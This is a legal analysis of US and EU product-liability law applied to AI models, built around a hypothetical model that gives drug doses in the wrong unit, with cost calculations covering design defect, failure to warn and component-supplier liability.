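Repairs to a model usually have side effects. Suppose the safer version costs $20 million a year and removes 90 percent of the wrong doses, preventing $45 million of the $50 million yearly harm. Because it is more cautious, it also refuses 0.5 percent of the 50 million dosage questions, or 250,000. At $20 per lost answer, the refusals cost clinics another $5 million. The total cost of $25 million is less than the $45 million of harm prevented, so the current design fails the risk-utility test.

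The result depends heavily on the refusal rate. If *r* is the share of dosage questions that the safer version refuses, its total yearly cost is

$20 million + *r* × $1 billion.

| Refusal rate | Harm prevented | Cost of the safer version | Current design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $45 million | $25 million | Fails |
| 2.5% | $45 million | $45 million | Breaks even |
| 3% | $45 million | $50 million | Passes |

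If the refusal rate were 3 percent, jurors who followed the arithmetic would find for the developer, even though the current design injures 25 people a year. Under the consumer-expectations test, they could still find for the patient because the refusals would be irrelevant.

The two sides would also dispute the $20 figure. If a nurse who gets no answer has to call a pharmacist, and the delay costs $100, the safer version breaks even at a refusal rate of only 0.5 percent.

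A developer that wins this argument may still lose the case, because the claimant can propose another design. If the error occurs only in records with the unusual abbreviation, a filter could refuse just the 50,000 questions a year that draw on those records. The filter would forgo answers worth $1 million and prevent every wrong dose. A developer that knows what triggers a failure can therefore repair it cheaply, and will find it much harder to defend not doing so.

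The claimant may also have to show that the safer version would have prevented her own injury. It probably would have if it removes 90 percent of wrong doses. If it removes only 40 percent, it would prevent ten injuries a year, but each patient would struggle to show that hers would have been one of the ten. It could help if the developer has kept the nurse's original question, because an expert can then put it to both versions several hundred times and compare the answers.

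### Side effects in a general-purpose model

So far the calculation has covered only dosage questions, but the same model may also write code and summarise contracts. Suppose it answers 3 billion other questions a year, and the retraining makes it refuse one in 1,000 of them. If each refusal costs $10, the safer version costs another $30 million, which brings the total to $55 million, and the retraining is no longer worthwhile. A filter that acts only on dosage answers avoids the extra cost, so the claimant would do better to propose the filter.

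Developers might prefer a broader comparison, because almost no single failure mode could outweigh the benefits of a model worth $10 billion a year to its users. *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, which surveys appellate decisions from across the United States, found that courts generally describe the test as a comparison of the whole product's risks with its whole utility. According to the article, that description is wrong, and jurors ordinarily weigh only the costs and benefits of the disputed feature. For a model, the narrower comparison is fair only if it includes any harm the repair does to other uses. California's jury instruction allows this, since jurors consider the disadvantages of the alternative design.

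### Whether the fault lies in the product or the procedure

In *Barker*, the California Supreme Court wanted jurors to focus on the product rather than on the manufacturer's conduct. Ramakrishnan worries that this focus distracts jurors from poor testing, when nobody chose the harmful behaviour, and also from poor supervision. He describes a developer whose software flags suspicious use of a model for employees to review. If the employees review it badly and someone misuses the model, the model may not be defective, and a jury looking for a better design may overlook the carelessness.

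The claimant can usually add a negligence claim, but bringing a product claim in the same trial may weaken the negligence claim. Ramakrishnan cites *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), in which a California appeals court held that jurors could not find a car's design sound and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) considers product liability one of the most promising ways to deal with harm from AI, because it focuses on defects in the AI product itself. She had already answered the objection about procedures in an earlier article, which Ramakrishnan quotes, by arguing that a developer's choices, from cleaning the training data to testing the model, can all serve as evidence in a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks jurors will sometimes misjudge the importance of these choices if they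 have to treat them as aspects of a design.

Sharkey's argument is stronger for the dose error. The claimant can point to a specific alternative, such as the filter, and use test results to show that it works. She does not have to find out which employee ignored a complaint or why a manager cancelled a test, though both facts would help her.

Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger for a model that endorses delusions. If nobody knows how to train a model that reliably avoids this, the claimant's best argument may be that the developer tested too little or did not watch for signs of distress in users. Calling better testing or monitoring an alternative design would then only confuse the jury. Sharkey's later work also suggests that one framework need not fit every case. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different approaches to liability for different kinds of AI.

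### Inferring a defect from bad behaviour

Some failures are so plain that a claimant should perhaps not need to propose a safer alternative. If a new car's brakes fail on its first journey, many states let the jury infer that the car was defective, even if nobody can find the faulty part. Ramakrishnan wants a similar doctrine in negligence law. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned would reach the jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong, and the jury would be allowed, but not required, to find in her favour.

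He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers anything a model does that would be a serious and harmful legal wrong, such as a crime, if a person did it. The second covers any violation of a clear safety expectation held by the model's users or other people. Encouraging a suicidal user to kill himself would meet both definitions. The dose error meets the second, since nurses clearly expect micrograms when the record says micrograms.

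Such a rule would also help claimants who cannot find an expert. Many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, and some probably still own shares in those companies. Ramakrishnan adds that independent testing organisations depend on developers for access to models, and so have a reason not to testify against developers.

A stricter rule would make the developer liable for every malfunction, however careful it had been. This could discourage developers from adding safety features, depending on how courts defined a malfunction. The current Restatement treats a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design. An airbag designed to inflate in a crash of a certain force has not malfunctioned if it inflates as intended and the passenger is still hurt. But the goal of an AI safety feature is often an outcome, such as "block wrong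 doses". Every wrong dose that got past the filter would then be a departure from the intended design, and the developer would be liable for it because it had added the filter.

The tax would not always change the developer's decision. Suppose the filter misses 50 of the 500 wrong doses, and those 50 cause $5 million of harm. A developer that would otherwise be liable for the full $50 million should still install it. The tax is more likely to discourage a safety feature if the developer would probably escape liability without one, for instance because claimants could not prove that the feature was worth having. Courts could reduce the problem by defining a malfunction by what properly informed users expect, since such users do not expect a filter to catch everything. Ramakrishnan's version is also milder than strict liability, because a careful developer could still persuade the jury that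 it had not been negligent.

### The European standard

The European Union's Directive is closer to the consumer-expectations test, since defectiveness depends on the safety people are entitled to expect. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. For a product whose purpose is to prevent harm, the court also considers any failure to prevent it. A company that sells a unit checker as a separate safety product could therefore face a mild form of the tax.

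A product is not defective merely because a better product or update has come onto the market. A claimant may still be able to use an improved model, together with other circumstances, as evidence that people were entitled to expect more from its predecessor.

The Directive also contains several presumptions that make defects and causation easier to prove. The court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctions or violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such defects.

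Another presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulties in proving their case because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. If such a claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court presumes the defect, and the same rule applies to causation. This could matter a great deal for AI. The family of a user with delusions might rely on it, though they would need to show more than a possibility that the model made his illness worse. For the dose error, a claimant may need only the presumption about obvious malfunctions. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

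### Holding back a safer version

A developer may keep supplying an old model when it has a safer one ready, perhaps because the safer one costs more to run. The California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) concerned a similar accusation against the drug company Gilead. According to Justia's summary of the lower court's ruling, about 24,000 people claimed that Gilead's HIV drug TDF had caused them injuries, including kidney and bone damage. Gilead had also invented a similar drug, TAF. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, after a 14-day trial with 30 patients, and did not bring it to market until 2015. The claimants alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and delayed it to protect sales of TDF. Gilead denied this.

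The claimants argued that Gilead had been negligent in delaying the alternative, not that TDF was defective. The lower court let the negligence claim proceed, but on 3 August 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, with one judge dissenting. It held that a drug company owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to market an allegedly safer one. The court reasoned that a company cannot reliably know from early trials that the new drug is safer, and that patients would benefit only if later trials succeeded, the regulator approved the drug and doctors prescribed it. The judges also worried that companies would stop studying alternatives if the results could support a lawsuit, which is close to Wagner's argument about ignorance.

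The court did not decide whether the same rule applies outside the drug industry. But it warned that the claimants' theory could expose a carmaker to liability for not offering automatic emergency braking sooner, even if its cars were not defective.

A patient injured by the dose error can avoid the main difficulty Gilead's claimants faced by arguing that the old model was defective. The California Supreme Court left such claims intact, including claims that a product was negligently designed because a better design was available. The unreleased model would then be evidence that a safer design was feasible. The patient would also have an advantage over those claimants, because California exempts the design of prescription drugs, but not software, from strict liability.

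The court's doubts about what a company can know also apply less to the dose error. Gilead estimated that completing the trials and bringing TAF to market would cost about $100 million. A developer could test both models on the same 300,000 dosage questions for $60,000, at ten cents per answer, and then move every customer of a hosted model to the safer one. Showing that a new model was less likely to make delusions worse would be much harder.

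The ruling may cause more trouble for claims about a developer's procedures. Chief Justice Guerrero would have held that a manufacturer can never be negligent towards users of its product unless the product is defective. The majority expressed serious doubts about negligence claims without a defect but left the question open. If California courts classify models as products and later adopt her view, a developer could argue that careless testing or monitoring does not make it liable to users unless the model itself was defective. Negligence law would then no longer reliably cover the failures that Ramakrishnan expects product liability to miss.

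## Failure to warn: who must be told, and whether telling them is enough

A patient who cannot show that a safer model was possible may still win a claim for failure to warn. She argues that the developer knew or should have known about the dose error, and that someone would have prevented her overdose if warned. When several companies stand between the developer and the patient, it is not obvious whom the developer should have warned.

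### What the patient has to prove

California's standard jury instruction on failure to warn, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), requires the claimant to prove seven elements. The defendant must have made, distributed or sold the product, and the product must have had a risk that was known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, at the time. The risk must have been a substantial danger in foreseeable use or misuse, ordinary consumers must not have recognised it, and the defendant must have failed to warn of it adequately. Finally, the claimant must have suffered harm, and the lack of a warning must have been a substantial factor in causing it.

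Under the instruction's notes, a manufacturer has to keep up with what an expert in its field would know. This may not help the patient much with the dose error, since outside scientists are unlikely to have studied one model's errors with one abbreviation. The patient will probably rely on the developer's own test results and the complaints it received.

A failure-to-warn claim requires that ordinary consumers did not recognise the risk, so a company has no duty to warn of an obvious danger. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70 percent thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). A developer therefore probably has little duty to warn that its model can be wrong. It has a much clearer duty to disclose the unit error, because nobody could guess it from general experience.

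California excuses drug companies from warning of risks so remote and insignificant as to be negligible. The developer might argue that an error in one answer out of 100,000 is also too rare to mention, but an error that injures 25 people a year would be hard to call negligible.

### Proving that someone would have listened

The last element is often the hardest to prove, because the patient has to show what people would have done with a warning they never received. Some states apply a heeding presumption, which means the court assumes people would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. New Jersey courts apply it to injured workers, reasoning that it fits the manufacturer's basic duty to warn and fairly reduces the victim's burden of proof.

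Other states leave the burden with the claimant. California is one, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case*, which cites a 2010 decision in two plumbers' suit against a gas company. In Alabama, the claimant needs substantial evidence that someone would have read and heeded the warning and that it would have prevented the accident, according to Bexis's (2014) state-by-state survey for a blog that favours defendants.

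The presumption can affect whether a developer warns anyone. Suppose an honest notice about the dose error would cost the developer $20 million a year in lost sales. If the developer stayed silent and only 30 percent of injured patients could prove that someone would have acted on a notice, it would expect at most $15 million in claims from $50 million of harm, so silence would cost less. With the presumption, claims could approach the full $50 million. Geistfeld argues in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* that sellers will not have enough incentive to warn about risks they cannot avoid unless courts presume causation.

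### When the developer can leave the warning to someone else

For prescription drugs and many medical devices, the learned-intermediary rule lets the manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient. Justice Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, explains that patients usually cannot evaluate highly technical information, while a doctor can weigh it against each patient's needs. If the manufacturer adequately warns the doctor and the doctor says nothing, the patient can sue only the doctor.

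Michelle Himes received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times and said it caused permanent memory loss and brain damage. Her doctor would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. The California Supreme Court held that she could still prove causation by showing that he would have told her about the stronger warning and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite his advice.

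The learned-intermediary rule fits foundation models poorly, because a general-purpose model is not a prescription product and a company that writes a dosage app does not examine patients or decide on their treatment. But a patient could borrow the reasoning about causation in *Himes* to argue that the integrator would have passed a warning from the developer on to the clinic, and that a prudent nurse would then have compared the units.

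A developer is more likely to rely on the sophisticated-intermediary rule, which the California Supreme Court adopted in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). William Webb was a warehouse worker and driver who handled asbestos cement pipe in the 1970s and later developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn a company that knew so much about asbestos. The jury assigned 18 percent of the fault to Special Electric and 49 percent to Johns-Manville. The trial judge overrode the finding against Special Electric, but the Supreme Court ruled that this was an error.

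Under this rule, a supplier satisfies its duty to end users if it adequately warns the buyer and reasonably relies on the buyer to warn them. It can skip its warning to the buyer only if it knows that the buyer is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. The supplier has to prove all this, and Special Electric had not. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other kinds. At least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

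An integrator is in a similar position to Johns-Manville. It knows that models make mistakes, but it may not know that this model confuses milligrams with micrograms. *Webb* concerned a raw material, but its holding could apply to many types of component supplier, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016).

Whether the developer can reasonably rely on integrators depends on how serious the danger is, how likely they are to pass on the warning and whether the developer could effectively warn users itself. A thousandfold overdose can kill, so the developer may have to ask integrators what they have done about the error, not just email them a warning. Integrators have their own duty to warn customers, which makes the developer's reliance more reasonable. But the California Supreme Court noted that an intermediary may withhold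 a warning that would make its product less attractive. A company that advertises its app as a way to avoid dosing mistakes has an obvious reason to withhold a warning about dosing errors. If complaints about wrong doses keep coming from one integrator's customers, the developer can hardly keep assuming that this integrator has acted.

California courts have excused the supplier of the sulphuric acid in a drain cleaner because it had no control over the packaging. The developer of a hosted model has more control, since its model generates the text the nurse reads. The developer could add a caution to every answer that draws on a record with the troublesome abbreviation, although an integrator might remove it. A developer that has released its weights can do little more than publish a notice alongside the files.

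Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, who dissented in part, thought that information technology might now allow even suppliers of raw materials to find and warn the people at risk. She also objected to excusing a supplier because its buyer should have known of the danger, when warning a direct buyer is so easy. This objection is particularly strong for a hosted model, because the developer bills each of its 1,000 integrators and so knows how to contact them.

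*Persons v. Salomon* (1990), which *Webb* discusses, suggests what a developer should do. A manufacturer knew that its ski bindings were incompatible with certain untreated plastic boots. It told a rental shop about the problem and explained how to recognise and treat the boots, but did not warn individual skiers. An appeals court held that this was enough, because the manufacturer had no effective way to reach skiers and the shop had its own duty to protect them.

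### What developers tell people now

Developers mostly disclose weaknesses in safety reports, usage policies and on-screen notices. OpenAI's April 2025 safety report for its o3 model gave a 33 percent rate of invented facts on a test of questions about people. That figure is useful to an integrator building a biography tool, but it doesn't measure errors in drug doses. Even a report that mentioned the unit error might not be an adequate warning if the mention was buried in a long document that few integrators read. The jury usually decides whether a warning was adequate.

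Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. That rule would not have prevented the overdose, because the nurse who was given the wrong dosing figure is a licensed professional. A developer that knows clinics use its model for dosing has to expect some of them to use it carelessly.

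Contracts can help the developer more. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which concerned software for preventing heart disease. The licence said the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care in negligence on those matters. A licence like this assigns responsibility to the clinic but does not identify the failures it should look for. Hogan Lovells advises companies to present medical AI as an aid to professional judgement, but recognises that they may struggle to disclose failure modes without overstating the risk or making the product less useful.

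On-screen notices, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", appear in the developer's own products. A nurse using an integrator's app sees one only if the integrator has added it. Even then, the notice may not protect the integrator. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the airline's website.

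### Two notices about the dose error

Suppose the developer can send integrators one of two notices. The general notice says that the model may make mistakes and users should check important answers. The specific notice says that when a drug record contains a certain abbreviation for micrograms, about one answer in 100 gives the dose in milligrams, and that the app should check the unit in the answer against the record.

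An integrator that took the general notice seriously would have to check every answer. The table is based on the assumption that a nurse or pharmacist does this by hand, at $1 per answer.

| | General notice | Specific notice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to check each year | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Yearly cost of checking | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Checks per integrator each year | 50,000 | 50 |
| Wrong doses among the checked answers | 500 | 500 |

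Following the general notice would cost as much as the harm it prevented, so a sensible integrator would ignore it. Following the specific notice costs each integrator $50 a year. If the developer had not found the trigger, it could still say that the model sometimes gives the wrong unit and recommend an automatic comparison for every dosage answer. Only the specific notice resembles the advice the ski-binding manufacturer gave the rental shop.

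### Whether people heed AI warnings

Research on users also favours specific warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to inaccurate AI answers. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its advice on diagnoses. In another, people caught more errors across three kinds of task when they were told where the AI tended to fail.

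Explaining why AI makes mistakes may not stop its false claims from influencing people. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes an experiment that compared a bare disclaimer with an explanation that AI models learn from biased data and sometimes fabricate information. According to Blanchard and colleagues, warnings about AI as a source have made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of specific false claims.

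Two smaller pieces of evidence point the same way. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, the effect of disclaimers on people's willingness to seek a second opinion varied by scenario. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found disclaimers ineffective among 52 mostly young and highly educated people, but it relied on participants' own ratings and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

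In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, three of whom work for Google, 75 percent of the 890 people who gave a usable answer said they checked AI output at least sometimes. However, 11 percent said they checked when something looked suspicious, and a wrong unit may not look suspicious. Respondents disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to verify the results. Some asked how often AI is wrong and how they were supposed to check, and one complained that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

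All this evidence concerns individual users. An integrator's engineers might respond better to a specific notice, because they can build the comparison into the app once and it will work even when the nurse is tired or busy.

In court, the evidence could help either side. A developer that sent no warning could use it to rebut the heeding presumption, by arguing that nobody would have paid attention to one. But the evidence would count against a developer that sent only a general notice, because it suggests that the notice protected hardly anyone.

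### A notice instead of a repair

A notice costs much less than retraining a model. Suppose a specific notice costs $100,000 and retraining costs $20 million a year. If the notice ended the developer's liability, a developer that considered only its own costs would send it and leave the error in place, no matter how few integrators acted on the notice.

The older Restatement came close to letting a warning substitute for a safer design. Under one of its comments, a product with a warning was not defective if it was safe for people who followed the warning. The current version rejects that approach, stating that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a company can reasonably design a risk out of its product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

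The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows that a manufacturer can be liable even for a danger it clearly warned about. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this combination and pictured a worker thrown into the air. Martinez thought the rim was the right size because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. His expert testified that a stronger wire bead, the part that holds the tyre to the rim, would have prevented the explosion. The jury held Goodrich wholly responsible and awarded $5.5 million in compensation.

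The court rejected Goodrich's argument that its label made the tyre safe. It treated the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh, and observed that people often fail to follow basic instructions. The dissenting judges thought the label was clear and Martinez could have followed it. That objection is weaker in the dose example, because the patient never sees the notice the developer sends to integrators.

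The recitals to the European Union's Directive, which explain the purpose of its rules, similarly state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. They add that a company cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

A warning that works can still affect the outcome, because it reduces the harm that a repair would prevent. Take again the retrained model that costs $25 million a year and removes 90 percent of wrong doses. If integrators handling a share *s* of the traffic have already acted on the notice, retraining prevents harm worth

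0.9 × $50 million × (1 − *s*).

Retraining prevents more harm than its $25 million cost as long as *s*, the share of traffic already protected, is below about 44 percent. If half the traffic is protected, retraining prevents only $22.5 million of harm, and the risk-utility test no longer requires it. If only a tenth is protected, retraining prevents $40.5 million of harm, and the developer should retrain. A general notice that nobody follows does not weaken the case for retraining.

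Even an effective notice might not protect the developer. If the developer can explain to 1,000 integrators how to catch the error, it can probably add the same check to its own hosted model. The claimant would then propose that check as the alternative design.

The developer's position is better if nobody yet knows how to remove the failure. The Restatement says that adequate warnings will then normally make the product reasonably safe. A developer of a general assistant that sometimes invents facts might give adequate warning by publishing error rates by subject and recommending ways to check the answers.

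The word "normally" matters for a model that endorses delusions. A line of text under the conversation is unlikely to protect a user who trusts a chatbot over his family. The developer could instead tell makers of companion apps what signs of distress to watch for and when to end a conversation. If that did not work either, a court might reason, as in *Lance v. Wyeth*, that the developer should have withdrawn the model.

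If the law accepts a warning when no repair is available, the developer also has less reason to look for a repair. Competition limits this problem. Goodyear, Yokohama and General Tire had begun using a stronger bead in some light-truck tyres by 1982, eight years before Goodrich made the tyre that injured Martinez. Similarly, when one developer finds a way to stop a model from endorsing delusions, its competitors will find it harder to argue that a warning was the best they could do.

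## When the supplier of a component answers for the finished product

The developer in the dose example can defend against a claim for design defect or failure to warn by pointing out that it did not make the app the nurse used. The integrator sold the finished product, so the patient can sue it for any defect in that product, including one in another firm's part. Whether the patient can also sue the developer depends on the rules for component suppliers, the firms whose parts other firms build into their own products.

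### Two ways for a supplier to become liable

American courts mostly follow section 5 of the Restatement's volume on product liability. The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) quotes the section and reports that every court to consider the question had adopted some form of the rule. A supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

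- The component is itself defective, and its defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A supplier that sells a sound part and stays out of the product's design is not liable, even if the buyer uses the part dangerously. In California, under the Judicial Council's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), the claimant has to prove that the part was defective or that the supplier took part in the product's design, although lawyers call the rule a defence.

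McArthur Davis, a labourer, lost three fingers and half his thumb in a metal press at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. The press, made by Komatsu, had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the machine when a hand breaks it. The factory had to switch the curtain off to run its production line, because a robot stood in the beam's path. Another company had drawn up the layout to the factory's specifications. Davis's own expert criticised the production line, not the press by itself. A federal trial judge ruled for Komatsu. An appeals court then asked the Tennessee court only to state the law, so the Tennessee court adopted section 5 without deciding who should win.

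The Restatement explains that it would be unjust and inefficient to hold the supplier of a sound part liable for another firm's design. The supplier would have to scrutinise products it did not help develop, and learn enough about each to second-guess the company already responsible for it. Suppose the developer supplies its model to 20,000 firms, most of them outside medicine. Reviewing every firm's product at $10,000 each would cost $200 million.

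This reasoning does not excuse a developer from testing its own model for dosing errors, which costs $30,000 no matter how many firms use the model.

### Dangers that come from another firm's part

A supplier of one part of a finished product is not usually responsible for other suppliers' parts. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Patrick O'Neil, who supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier in the 1960s and died of an asbestos-related cancer some 40 years later. His family sued two companies that had sold valves and pumps to the Navy at least 20 years before he came aboard. Some of that equipment had originally contained asbestos seals, but the Navy had long since replaced them with other firms' products and wrapped the equipment in other firms' insulation.

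The court held that the two companies were not liable, under either strict liability or negligence, even if they could have foreseen the danger. It recognised two exceptions. A company may be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, as when a power tool grinds metal into toxic dust, or if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of products. In an earlier case, a company had designed a factory bin for a particular spot, and its designer had visited the site without noticing a rotating shaft overhead. A worker cleaning the bin caught her arm in the shaft.

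Suppose a dosage app looks up drugs in a third firm's database. If the database entry has the wrong dose and the model repeats it accurately, the model's developer is in much the same position as the valve company. If the entry gives the dose in micrograms and the model writes milligrams, the harm comes from the model, and *O'Neil* does not help the developer.

One of the court's reasons also applies poorly to the developer. The judges said that manufacturers generally have no continuing business relationship with each other, and so cannot press each other to make safer products. That may be true of the developer and the database firm, but the developer of a hosted model deals with its integrators continuously and can make access depend on safety conditions.

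In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered naval equipment that needed asbestos to work as intended. The manufacturers had often delivered the equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later. The court held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. The ruling covers only maritime law.

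By analogy, the integrator would have to warn nurses about the model, because a dosage app built around a model can't work without one. The majority thought the maker of the finished product would often be better placed to warn than the maker of a part, who may not know how buyers will use the part. It left open whether the part's maker might also have a duty to warn. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that spreading the duty weakens the incentive to warn for the firm that understands the danger best. He also noted that everyone in the case agreed the companies supplying the asbestos had to warn of its known dangers.

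For the dose error, the developer is in the position of the asbestos supplier rather than the pump maker. Because it knows that clinics use its model for dosing, it also has the information that the majority expected the finished product's maker to have. An integrator that sees one wrong answer every two years may have no reason to know of the error.

### A general input or a part with its own flaw

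Developers would prefer courts to treat a foundation model as a raw material. Courts seldom hold suppliers of raw materials liable (Fischer, 2002), and they have repeatedly protected firms that supplied materials for medical implants. A California appeals court reasoned that suppliers of versatile goods such as chains, valves and gravel cannot become experts in every product that might contain them. Investigating each use and writing a warning for it could cost more than the material.

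On this view, a model is like steel. Steel that is strong enough for a garden gate may be too weak for a crane, and whoever chose it for the crane is then at fault. Similarly, a model may be accurate enough to draft letters but not to calculate doses. The developer sells one model for thousands of purposes, while the integrator chooses the purpose, writes the instructions and decides what checks to add. If courts made the developer responsible for the most demanding use anyone might find, it might withdraw the model from hospitals or charge every customer for precautions that only hospitals need.

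But raw materials can be defective too. Fischer cites an example from the older Restatement, in which the supplier of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic would be liable for the poisoning. The arsenic passes into every cup, and no reasonable recipe would make the beans safe. The unit error likewise passes into every product that queries the model about the affected records. Takata's faulty airbag inflators similarly ended up in many carmakers' vehicles.

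The developer could reply that contamination is a manufacturing defect, whereas the dose error is in every copy of the model. The Restatement's statement about contaminated raw materials, as quoted in the California jury instruction, refers to manufacturing defects. But section 5 covers any defective component, and a model involves much more design than gravel does. A claimant who can propose a specific alternative, such as a filter that checks units, is making an ordinary design defect claim about a component.

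California courts also consider four factors when a supplier's goods become part of another product: whether the goods are inherently dangerous, whether the buyer significantly alters them, whether the supplier helped design the finished product, and whether the buyer could discover and disclose the hazard. On the second factor, an app that passes the model's answer straight to the nurse hardly alters it. On the last, the rarity of the dose error weighs heavily against the developer.

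The Supreme Court of California's *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016) gives the patient another argument. Flavio Ramos worked for decades in a metal foundry and developed a lung disease, which he blamed on fumes from molten metal and dust from the plaster, sand and minerals used in the moulds. The suppliers argued that the component rule protected them. The court disagreed because Ramos's injury came from the materials themselves during their intended use, not from a finished product that contained them. Ramos alleged that the suppliers knew how the foundry would use their products and intended that use, and that some of them had designed their products to suit the foundry.

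The court ruled only that the case could continue, so Ramos still had to prove a defect or a failure to warn. His case differs somewhat from the patient's, because he was handling the materials before they became anything else, whereas the nurse uses a finished app. But the court also said that the rule protects suppliers when manufacturing changes or transforms a sound component into a different product. The patient could argue that a hosted model is still the same model when an app connects to it, and that its text harmed her when used as the developer intended. No court has yet decided whether connecting an app to a model counts as a transformation.

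The better comparison probably depends on the type of weakness, and one model can have several. The unit error is unacceptable in any use. Prompt injection resembles the problem with steel, since a model that follows hidden instructions does little harm while it summarises public web pages but can do a great deal if an integrator lets it send payments. Invented facts are harder to classify, because a rate that users tolerate in a general assistant may be unacceptable in a tool for lawyers.

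Test results can help show whether an error comes from the component or from the design of the app. If hundreds of apps by unrelated engineers all get the units wrong on the same records, their common component is the likely cause. If the error appears only in apps that shorten the record before sending it, the apps' design is the more likely cause.

### The dose error in four versions

In the simplest version, the integrator uses the hosted model unchanged. Its app sends the nurse's question and the drug record to the model and displays the answer. The patient can argue that the model itself is defective, but she needs the same evidence of a safer design as against the maker of a finished product. The developer may reply that the app should have compared the units. That could make the integrator liable as well, but it would not cure any defect in the model. The developer would have a better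 defence if it had sold the model only for drafting letters and the integrator had used it for dosing without permission.

In the second version, the integrator fine-tunes the model, training it further on the integrator's own examples, perhaps to make it write in the clinic's style. The patient now has to show whether the error came from the original model or from the extra training. Under the New Mexico jury instruction *Strict products liability; component part* (NMOneSource), a substantial change relieves the component's supplier only if the change itself was a cause of the harm. Fine-tuning that left the unit error unchanged would not relieve the developer.

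Suppose an expert asks both models 10,000 questions about the affected records, and the original gives 100 wrong doses. The table is based on the assumption that fine-tuning adds errors but does not remove any.

| Wrong doses after fine-tuning | Share the original would also have given |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 125 | 80% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 500 | 20% |

A claimant ordinarily has to show that her version of events is more likely than not. If fine-tuning raises the number of errors to 125, the original model probably caused her overdose. If it raises the number to 500, the original probably did not, unless her own question produces the error in both models. The developer can easily compare the two models if it hosts the fine-tuned version. If it released the weights instead, the integrator may be the only firm with a copy of that version.

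The developer may still be responsible for errors that fine-tuning introduced. Tennessee's statute excuses a manufacturer when an unforeseeable alteration made its product dangerous, but a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can foresee that customers will use it. The California court held in *O'Neil* that foreseeability alone is not enough for liability, so the claimant would also need to show a defect in what the developer supplied. She might do so if the developer knew that even harmless training examples often brought back a unit error the developer had corrected.

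In the third version, the developer supplies a filter that blocks doses in the wrong unit, and an integrator switches it off because it slows the app down. The developer can compare itself to Komatsu, whose light curtain would have stopped the press. But a press needs a guard because it is designed to come down with great force, while the model needs a filter because it wrongly changes micrograms to milligrams. The patient can argue that the model was defective all along and that the filter only hid the defect. The developer would answer that it supplied the model and filter together as one component, which was safe until the integrator switched off part of it.

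The developer's liability would depend heavily on how many integrators disable the filter. If 20 of the 1,000 do so, there are 10 wrong doses a year, causing an expected $1 million of harm, and the developer can plausibly blame those 20. If 600 do so, there are 300 wrong doses a year and an expected $30 million of harm. A developer that hosts the model could see in its own records that so many had disabled the filter. It would then have trouble arguing that the change was unforeseeable, or that a filter most customers had disabled was an adequate safeguard.

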